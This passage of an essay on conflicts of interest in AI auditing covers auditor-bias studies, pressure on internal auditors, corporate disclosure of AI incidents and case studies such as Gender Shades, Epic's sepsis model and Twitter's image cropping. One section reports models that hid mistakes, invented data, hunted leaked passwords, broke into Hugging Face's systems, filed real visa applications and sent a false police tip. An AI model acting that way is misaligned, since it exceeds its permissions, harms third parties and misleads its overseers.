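Accountants also have to make judgement calls. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer, such as when a company should record its revenue. They told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering putting money into it. The auditors then said whether the company's figures complied with the rules.

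Auditors working for the company approved 29% of the figures, against 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037), a difference of about 0.4 approvals per auditor over five cases. Whether figures comply with the rules doesn't depend on who the auditor works for, so an imaginary employer influenced at least one of the groups. When the auditors worked out what they thought the right figures were, those working for the company chose somewhat more favourable ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.081).

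The effect is modest, and the auditors filled in a questionnaire rather than auditing a company. But they had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. They also had no real client to please, whereas an employee who audits her own company's product has colleagues waiting to launch it.

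Moore and colleagues also tested whether people can put such a bias aside when they have a reason to. In a second experiment, 112 members of the public acted out the sale of a fictional company, half as buyers and sellers and half as their agents. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it came within $3 million of the $14 million set by a panel of experts. An honest estimate gave agents the best chance of the bonus, but sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, although their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

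The pay scheme made no significant difference. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing by helping their side, favoured it. With only about 19 agents on each pay scheme, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. Still, the result suggests that a company can't make its auditors impartial just by excluding them from the bonus scheme. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% of the estimates were that close.

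Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often don't know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If they are right, that is another reason to doubt SMACTR's advice to be mindful of one's own biases, since people who underestimate a bias will correct too little for it. It would be more useful to have someone with no stake in the product grade the same test results without seeing the first auditor's conclusion.

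### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that auditors report differently when their incentives change comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the auditors were outsiders but depended on the companies they audited. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire an auditor who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors can lose their licence for filing false reports, and they can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

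Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new audit system and left the rest under the existing one. Staff from engineering colleges then remeasured pollution at a sample of factories in both groups, usually within a few weeks of the auditor's visit.

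Under the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that only 41% did. Auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied. These errors go well beyond biased judgement of borderline cases. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

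The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

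False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms. The factories' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that drop, which shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

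The researchers introduced the changes as a package, and the fee also nearly doubled, so the trial can't show that the auditors became honest because the factories stopped paying them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Paying auditors from a central fund does little good if the factory can still pick its auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor still has a reason to skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost.

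The checks and the accuracy pay each appear to have had a separate effect, though the evidence for this is weaker because the researchers did not randomise them separately. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just when accuracy pay began. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate after engineers rechecked one of their factories.

A company can't stop paying its internal auditors, but it can check their work. Somebody outside the product team's chain of command could repeat a random fifth of the audit team's tests, and the company could reward auditors for accuracy instead of for launches. This would work best where the criterion is a number. Two engineers who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar readings, while two people who read the same chatbot conversation may disagree about whether the chatbot was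 manipulative. The Gujarat auditors also reported to a regulator that fined factories and cut off their electricity. Honest reports might have changed little if they had gone only to the factory's manager.

### Pressure to change a finding

*The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), a book by Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg, includes a survey of about 500 North American heads of internal audit. According to Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors*, 54.7% had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49.0% not to audit high-risk areas. The survey also found that 31.5% had been told to work in low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone. The pressure ranged from physical threats to cuts in staff and budgets, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense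 Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015).

The 49.0% figure is at least as worrying as the first, because an executive who keeps auditors away from a risky system never has to suppress a finding about it.

A larger survey found less pressure. In 2015, the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global body, asked respondents whether anyone had ever directed them to "suppress or significantly modify" a valid finding. Of the roughly 10,000 who answered, 23% said yes and 11% preferred not to say, Rittenberg reports in *Ethics and Pressure*. Among heads of audit, 29% said yes, still far below the 54.7% in the smaller survey. The wording may explain some of the gap, since some auditors may have been told to modify a finding, but not significantly. Pressure is evidently common, but it would be an exaggeration to say that most internal auditors have experienced it.

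Some of what auditors call pressure is honest disagreement. A manager may know something that the auditor doesn't, and "valid" in these surveys means valid in the auditor's opinion. However, when the institute asked a smaller group about the disputed finding, most chose the answer that it would reflect badly on important managers.

The pressure comes from boards and audit departments as well as executives. Among heads of audit who had experienced it, 38% named the chief executive as a source and 18% named the board or its audit committee, the group of directors who oversee auditing. Junior auditors most often named their own department (44%). Rittenberg suggests innocent reasons for this, such as inexperienced staff who raise trivial issues or write unclear drafts. But pressure within the department can also weaken a finding before it leaves the audit team, and then even a conscientious board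 would never see the original.

Of the auditors who resisted, 33% reported being excluded from meetings, while only 1% reported a demotion and 1% a pay cut. Exclusion is hard to prove as retaliation because nobody has to give a reason for not inviting someone. It also makes the next audit worse, because auditors hear about new projects in meetings.

*Internal auditors 'bullied into silence'* (King, 2022) reports that in a more recent Australian survey, 14% of respondents at a conference of internal auditors had been punished for an unfavourable report, in ways ranging from bullying to dismissal. One described pressure to change a report after the final version had come out. Conference attendees may not be typical of the profession.

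The respondents to these surveys were corporate internal auditors, whose work includes finances, operations and legal compliance, and none of the surveys concerned AI audits. AI ethics teams could well face more pressure, because many lack the professional code and the access to the board that corporate auditors often have. They could also face less, because an executive may not bother to suppress a finding that reveals nothing illegal and that nobody has to act on, since it is easier to acknowledge it and change nothing.

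### Findings that change nothing

In the Australian survey, 45% of respondents had made findings that their organisations did not act on in time. Peter Jones, who runs the institute's Australian branch, told King about a regulator's 2018 report on the Commonwealth Bank. Jones said the bank's internal auditors had raised red flags with the audit committee, but the committee and the managers ignored them, and the committee didn't pass them on to the board.

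Outsiders rarely learn how a company handles internal findings about an AI system. One dispute at Google became public in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models, including the energy needed to train them and the prejudices they pick up from huge collections of text. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru asked for an explanation and said she would arrange to leave if she didn't get one. Google ended her employment at once and called it a resignation, but Gebru said she was fired.

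Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper did not meet the company's standards. He wrote that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the researchers had left too little time for internal review. In February 2021, Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, for breaking its rules on confidential documents. Gebru and Mitchell had both helped write SMACTR, a procedure for internal audits at companies like Google, and both lost their jobs there within about a year of its publication.

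Raji and colleagues cite the dispute as an example of the conflict of interest in first-party audits, and note that language models later became critical to Google's product plans. Raji had written SMACTR with both women, so she is not a neutral observer. The disputed paper was also academic research rather than an audit of a particular product, and Dean may have sincerely thought it was poor. But Google decided whether its employees could put their names to the criticism. The paper still came out in 2021 with its outside authors, but an internal audit report usually has no outside authors who can publish it.

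Raji and colleagues also mention reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation campaigns. There, as at the Commonwealth Bank, employees seem to have reported the problems.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document from Facebook's parent company, Meta, that set out in more than 200 pages what its chatbots were allowed to say. Among other things, they could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document's authenticity and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and should never have been there. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its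 policies inconsistently.

It isn't clear where Meta's review failed. If the passages were a mistake, as Stone said, several departments approved a document that nobody had read carefully enough. The reviewers may instead have read the passages and accepted them, or someone may have objected and lost the argument. In each case, the ethicist's approval gave false reassurance. Meta fixed the written rules without any new test or technology, by deleting the passages once a journalist had seen them.

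### Why findings stay inside the company

Secrecy is partly a matter of professional ethics. The Institute of Internal Auditors' code forbids members to disclose what they learn without authority, unless they have a legal or professional duty to do so. The rule is useful because engineers would tell an auditor much less if they expected to read their words in a newspaper. Jones told King that an employer may also pay a dismissed auditor extra to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

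The law gives companies another reason. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to obtain legal advice. If a lawyer commissions an audit to advise the company, the company may be able to withhold the report from someone who sues it. A related rule protects material that lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

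Privilege protects communications with a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. A customer who sues Company X could still demand the photo booth's test results, even if she couldn't get the lawyer's memo about them. But she would first have to suspect that the tests existed. A company can also lose privilege over a report by showing it to outsiders, so its lawyers may want to keep the report from most people, even some of the engineers who could learn from it.

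Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes the resulting dilemma. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Other engineers need these details to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can use them to show that the company knew about a danger. An engineer who understands this may describe a fault by phone instead of in an email, leaving a gap in the audit file.

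One answer is a safe harbour, a legal rule that spares companies some penalties if they report a problem early and honestly. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends trying one. But people harmed by the system may also want to use the report as evidence. A safe harbour that kept the report out of court could leave them without compensation, while one that only reduced government fines would affect them little.

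### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must tell investors about important risks and events, so AI problems might appear in their filings. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how often that happens. They matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed US companies, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms that relies mainly on media coverage. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and event-driven filings from the following 12 months.

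| What the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a related legal consequence, such as an investigation | 3 |
| Only general language about a similar technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The companies identified four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%. Their language was often very general, and it matched both the technology and the kind of harm for only 84 of the incidents. An investor might read that AI "could produce biased results" without learning that it already had.

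The incidents that companies disclosed tended to involve large sums of money or formal legal proceedings. They included a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and one of about $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. How severely victims were harmed seemed to matter less. Companies gave substantive information about only two of the 42 most severe incidents, but the whole sample contained only seven such disclosures, so the study could have detected only a very strong pattern.

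Consistent with this explanation, the five companies with the most incidents gave substantive information about 3 of their 254 incidents (1.2%), while the other 16 companies did so for 4 of 53 (7.5%). A $300 million loss is a crisis for a company of Zillow's size, but investors in Alphabet, which had 86 of the incidents, might barely notice it.

The study is limited evidence about internal audits. The media had already reported these incidents, so the companies were not keeping them secret, and nobody knows how many an internal auditor had predicted. Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to a reasonable investor, not every harm, and Chincholikar and Chawla stress that they found no evidence of lawbreaking. But if companies seldom mention harms already in the news, they are unlikely to volunteer an audit finding that no journalist has heard about.

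### Companies that do disclose

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had misbehaved, as Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. During training, for example, one model tried to hide its mistakes and invented missing data. Another searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other people's leaked passwords to online services, and made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. No law seems to have forced OpenAI to publish these findings, and many of them were embarrassing.

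OpenAI also announced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. The company says it will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases will take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership.

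Anthropic made similar disclosures in October. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, the model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. They criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a faster reporting rule alone would not have helped much.

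These cases show that a company will sometimes publish findings that make it look bad, but they don't justify expecting the same for every kind of finding. OpenAI disclosed the six incidents soon after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and that break-in had put OpenAI's testing under intense scrutiny. The earliest incident had happened the previous October, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. All six involved models that did something nobody had asked them to do. A hiring tool that works as designed but rejects too many older applicants might not count as an incident.

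The public also can't tell how the published cases were selected. According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Axios reported ten days after OpenAI's announcement that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Many may be trivial or duplicates, but someone at each company has to decide which ones to make public, and that person has the same conflict of interest as an internal auditor.

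Reporting rules so far cover little of this. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that encourages companies to share near misses as well as incidents.

### A direct line to the board

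The usual remedy for pressure from executives is to let auditors report to the board, as most corporate internal auditors already do. In the institute's 2015 survey, 72% of heads of audit reported to the board or its audit committee on matters such as their plans and budgets. But in North America, managers still formally evaluated the performance of 61% of them, and a manager can use a performance review to punish an auditor for a finding without mentioning it.

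Miller and Rittenberg found that a strong relationship with the chair of the audit committee was a key protection against pressure. They also found that some committees didn't want to hear bad news and that the chief executive dominated others. The surveys don't show how much pressure a reporting line to the board prevents, because companies that give their auditors one may be better run in other ways too.

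A board is most likely to help when executives are hiding something that would hurt the company, such as a fault that could lead to an expensive recall. It is less likely to help when the company profits from something that harms outsiders. If a chatbot raises revenue by keeping lonely people talking for hours, the directors may consider the auditor's concerns fairly and still not act on them, because they answer to the shareholders who elect them.

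### The power to stop a launch

The power to block a release deals with inaction more directly than a report to the board, because the auditor doesn't have to persuade anyone to act. It doesn't reduce biased judgement and may make it worse, since an auditor whose approval is all that 200 colleagues still need to launch their product has a strong motive to find it acceptable.

Giving auditors the power to stop launches could also lead executives to apply pressure earlier. Executives who can't overrule a finding have more reason to prevent it, by declaring the system low-risk or keeping the auditors busy elsewhere. Nearly half of the North American heads of audit had already received instructions to stay away from high-risk areas. Auditors would therefore also need control over what they audit.

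A weaker version would let executives overrule the auditor only if they gave their reasons in writing and sent a copy to the board. The company could still launch the photo booth, and sometimes that would be the right decision. But a named person would have to sign a statement that the camera ignores one in five people with unusual smiles and that this is acceptable. Some executives would fix the camera rather than sign, while others would ask the company's lawyers whether legal privilege could protect the memo from disclosure.

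### Whistleblowers

When internal channels fail, an auditor can go to the authorities or the press, but few want to. Rittenberg told Accounting Today that he couldn't think of anyone he and Miller had interviewed who really wanted to be a whistleblower. The interviewees wanted the company's own governance to work. He advises auditors to decide in advance where to stand their ground and to be ready to leave if necessary. Leaving may save the auditor's integrity, but the company then has one fewer person who knows and cares about the problem.

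California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes speaking up somewhat safer. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the people who use it on the status of their reports.

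However, the law protects only reports of violations of the law itself and reports of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A biased hiring tool, a flattering chatbot or the photo booth would normally fall far short of that. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, so it might protect someone who reports illegal discrimination by a hiring tool. An auditor who reports something unethical but legal has much less protection.

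Anonymity is also especially difficult for auditors. If four people have seen a finding and one of them reports it anonymously, their manager can make a good guess at who it was.

### Following up on a fix

Whistleblowing is a last resort, and many neglected findings need only routine follow-up. A manager may agree that the camera should recognise more kinds of smile, promise to retrain it, and then move to another project. GovAI recommends that regulators require developers to make a plan for fixing each failure, and that somebody check whether they carried it out. A company could do the same with its internal findings by giving each one an owner and a deadline, and sending the board a list of overdue findings.

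The audit team would also have to test the system again before closing the finding. Otherwise, the easiest way to shorten the list of open findings is to mark them as done without fixing them. Doing fewer audits also keeps the list short. One respondent to the Australian survey wrote that senior managers wanted fewer audits each year because they did not like to see so many outstanding items.

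## How often do outsiders find what internal review missed?

Nobody knows how often internal auditors miss ethical problems, because companies don't disclose most of the problems those auditors catch. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic studies and the work of auditors outside universities. They observe that companies rarely publish an internal audit team's findings about a particular product. Hired auditors can be just as discreet, and one law firm in the review markets much of its AI work as "privileged and confidential". Journalists and academics, by contrast, usually look for problems in order to publish them.

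Public cases are not enough to calculate the share of ethical problems that internal audits miss, because the total number of problems is unknown. Suppose a group of companies builds products with 1,000 ethical problems. In-house auditors find 900, which the companies quietly fix, and outsiders later publish 40 of the remaining 100. The auditors missed 10% of the problems. If they had found only 100, and outsiders had published 40 of the remaining 900, the auditors would have missed 90%. In both cases, the public would see only 40 problems, all of which the auditors missed.

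Outside audits that find nothing are also hard to count. Outsiders tend to choose products they already suspect, and a paper that reports no problems is less interesting. Case histories can't provide a rate, but they can show what kinds of problems internal review misses and why.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify people in photographs as male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of men with lighter skin but up to 34.7% of women with darker skin. The portraits had steady lighting and showed people facing the camera, so ordinary snapshots might well have produced more errors.

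The companies hadn't published results by skin type, so we can't tell whether their own testers had missed the problem or found it and not fixed it. Public test sets would have done little to reveal it. In the two that Buolamwini and Gebru examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could do badly on everyone else and still score well on average. The audit wasn't entirely external, because Gebru worked at Microsoft's research division when the paper came out.

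Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company, according to a summary of the results. The paper also tested two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos, whose products misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively. Both companies could have read *Gender Shades* and run a similar test themselves. There were no earlier figures for these two, so their products may have improved somewhat, but they were still well behind.

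By October 2019, the evidence was more mixed. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in *Saving Face*, using pictures of 80 celebrities divided equally into darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the groups each product handled best and worst.

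| | Gender | Age | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 8.02 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 9.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 3.00 |

Microsoft and Amazon, which outsiders had publicly criticised for guessing gender less accurately for some groups than others, had almost closed that gap, but Clarifai, which no earlier public audit had covered, had not. Microsoft and Amazon were both far worse at guessing age for darker-skinned women than for their best group. *Saving Face* suggests that outside audits may push companies to fix only the tasks the audits measure. The figures fit that explanation, but age is also harder to guess than gender, and without earlier results for age we can't tell whether that gap had been shrinking too.

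In smile detection, the photo booth's task, all three products did worst on lighter-skinned men. Each group had only 20 people, so this may not hold more widely, but auditors who had read *Gender Shades* and checked only darker-skinned women would have missed it. Clarifai's smile detector was right 56% of the time on a set in which half the people were smiling, barely better than guessing.

### An outside tester with the same blind spot

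According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards institute NIST began measuring demographic differences in its regular face-recognition tests only in 2019, after *Gender Shades* was published.

NIST had come close earlier. According to Buolamwini and Gebru, its 2015 report on gender classification found that the software did worse on women than on men. The report also used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of the ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. That same year, NIST released one of the two test sets that Buolamwini and Gebru later examined. Its creators aimed for geographic diversity, but 79.6% of the people in it had lighter skin.

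NIST's staff considered diversity but chose categories that hid the largest gap. If a company had hired NIST in 2015 to check its work independently, NIST would probably not have warned it about that gap.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high.

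Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If you pick at random one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the AUROC is the chance that the model gives the first patient the higher score. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction tool. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's own hospital and got 0.63, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The tool sent alerts about almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. The hospital was an Epic customer, so this was a second-party audit, and the researchers had patient records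 that an academic without such a connection would have struggled to get.

Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently, and Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic had miscalculated. Epic used the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or a laboratory test. Singh objected that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and that a model built this way learns to predict the cases they recognise.

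Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much depends on when the model makes its prediction. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and calculated the AUROC in three ways:

| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
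| Only those before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |

Some drop is expected because the model has less information early in a stay, but 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from signs that doctors were already worried. An internal test could therefore be arithmetically correct and still not show what matters most to a doctor, whether an alert will give her new information.

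Outsiders' published tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Anyone who compared Epic's own figures with only the best of these would have concluded that its internal testing was fine.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and this time its figures held up. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old version, running silently on the same patients, got 0.65 to 0.84. They also checked results by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for which the new model did disproportionately badly.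 They got Epic's figures from a video call with two of its employees, which suggests how hard it can be for outsiders to find internal results to compare with their own.

Alerts can be unreliable even when the model's AUROC is good. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis, depending on the health system. The AUROC also leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. All four health systems had already adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results don't apply to hospitals that skip this step.

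In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

### Twitter's image cropping

In 2018, Twitter replaced the software that cropped photos for previews. The old version looked for faces, while the new version predicted where people would look first and cropped the photo around that point. In September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that the new version favoured his face over his Black colleague's. Over the weekend, other users tested it with people of different races, genders and ages, as Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) recounts.

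Twitter tested its image-cropping software for racial and gender bias before launch and found none, according to its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). Staff put two faces side by side and recorded which one the software chose, repeating this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, and male and female.

After the complaints, three Twitter employees repeated the exercise with 10,000 pairs per comparison. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, found that the software did have preferences. In Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the company summarised them as differences from an even 50–50 split:

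- 8 points in favour of women over men
- 4 points in favour of white people over Black people
- 7 points in favour of white women over Black women
- 2 points in favour of white men over Black men

The size of the first test explains part of the discrepancy. If the software has no preference and auditors test n pairs, chance alone will usually keep the result within this distance of 50%:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

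The margin of error is about 7 percentage points for 200 pairs and 1 point for 10,000 pairs. If the software chose white faces 54% of the time, the first test had only about a 20% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. It had about a 60% chance of detecting the preference for women. The first test also didn't compare white women with Black women, and the racial gap was much larger among women than among men.

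Sample size probably isn't the whole explanation. In a smaller sample, Yee and colleagues found a 10-point preference for Asian faces over white ones, which a test of 200 pairs would have detected almost 80% of the time. The choice of photos may have mattered too. The employees suspected that the software responded to contrast, since most of their photos had dark backgrounds that made lighter skin stand out. When they scored each photo separately instead of joining two together, the preference for white men over Black men reversed.

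One Twitter user had already run 92 trials with photos on a plain white background and found a preference for Black faces. Users were right to be suspicious, but their examples couldn't show how large the bias was or even which group it would favor on a different background. Twitter's staff determined both after outsiders gave them a reason to look again. Similarly, at Microsoft, a newspaper supplied the lead and the company's records then confirmed parts of the story. Such cases are hard to credit to either outsiders or internal reviewers, which also makes a miss rate hard to calculate.

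Users had also complained that the software sometimes cropped photos of women to show their bodies instead of their faces. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of each gender and found that at most three in each group were cropped away from the head, usually towards something such as the number on a sports shirt. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane then tested the software on 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events. The crop focused on the body in 138 of them (41%).

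The two results are compatible. Red-carpet photos usually have company logos in the background, and the software tended to crop toward the logos, which were often at the height of a woman's chest or hips. Twitter's employees had sampled celebrity photos in general, while Prabhu and colleagues looked for the kind of photo users had complained about. Their 41% therefore applies to red-carpet photos, not to Twitter as a whole. They also ran the photos through Google's and Apple's software, which almost always kept the whole face in the picture, so the fault was avoidable.

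In August 2021, three months after Twitter began showing standard photos uncropped on phones, it invited the public to find more faults in its cropping software. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes entries on groups that its employees hadn't studied. These entries showed that the software rarely picked out people with white hair and favoured slimmer and younger faces, English text over Arabic script in memes, and emojis with lighter skin.

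Twitter's bias bounty for its cropping algorithm found many problems cheaply, with five winners sharing $7,000, but it was an easy case. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* points out that the cropping algorithm was relatively unimportant and that users could already test it by posting pictures. Twitter did not open the algorithms that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

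### When insiders find the fault

Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm because internal review found that it discriminated against women. An outsider would have struggled to find the bias, since a rejected applicant sees only her own result.

Amazon also sold the face-analysis product that misclassified almost a third of darker-skinned women in Raji and Buolamwini's test. A company can evidently catch a bias in one product and still sell another with a bias that outsiders can measure. Even a reliable miss rate for a whole company might therefore not help much in predicting whether its next audit will miss something.

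### Estimating what two reviews both missed

A company that has two teams review the same product can estimate how many problems neither team found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose team A finds 20 problems, team B finds 15, and 10 problems are on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every problem was equally easy to find, B's list is a fair sample of all the problems. A found 10 of the 15 problems on it, or two-thirds, so A's 20 problems should be about two-thirds of the total, N:

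20/N = 10/15, and so N = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together, the teams know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 problems, which leaves about five that nobody has found.

But suppose the product has another 30 problems that neither team can see. Perhaps everyone on both teams smiles readily for photographs, and none of them thinks about people who don't. The two lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30, and the company would believe it had found 25 of 30 problems when there were really 60.

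The estimate can also be too low when some problems are merely hard to find. For example, two teams might each have a 90% chance of finding each of 10 obvious problems and a 20% chance of finding each of 20 subtle ones. On average, each team would find 13 problems and they would share about 9, which gives an estimate of about 19 instead of 30. The overlap makes their work look thorough, but it consists mostly of obvious problems.

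The estimate can also be too high. If team B reads A's report first and concentrates on other things, the two lists might share only two problems, and the estimate rises to 20 × 15 / 2 = 150. For a usable estimate, both teams have to hand in their lists before either sees the other's. Somebody then has to decide which findings are the same. In Twitter's competition, for example, the winning entry showed that the software preferred younger faces, and the runner-up showed that it rarely chose people with white hair. Twitter treated the second finding as confirming the first, but another judge could have counted two problems.

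Twitter also noticed that several entries identified similar harms. There may have been little left to find, or the entrants may have read the same research on bias and worked to the same scoring rules.

If the company mainly wants to find more problems, it should choose a second team whose blind spots differ from the first team's, even if that team finds fewer problems overall. Team B added five problems to A's list. A less skilled team that found only 12 problems, three of them already on A's list, would add nine. An outside firm that hires from the same universities as the company and tests with the same public photographs may be more like team B.

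## Do outside audits close the gaps?

An outside firm brings auditors with a different employer and perhaps different blind spots. But Raji and colleagues argue in *Outsider Oversight* that an outside audit "may be functionally indistinguishable" from an internal one if the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and has few obligations afterwards.

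Suppose Company X hires consultants to audit the photo booth. The company asks them whether the smile detector works equally well for men and women, gives them the model card and a set of test pictures, and keeps the right to approve their report. The consultants could do honest, competent work and never learn about the woman whose smile the camera fails to detect. If they did find the problem, Company X could cut it from the report.

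### Who chooses and pays the auditor

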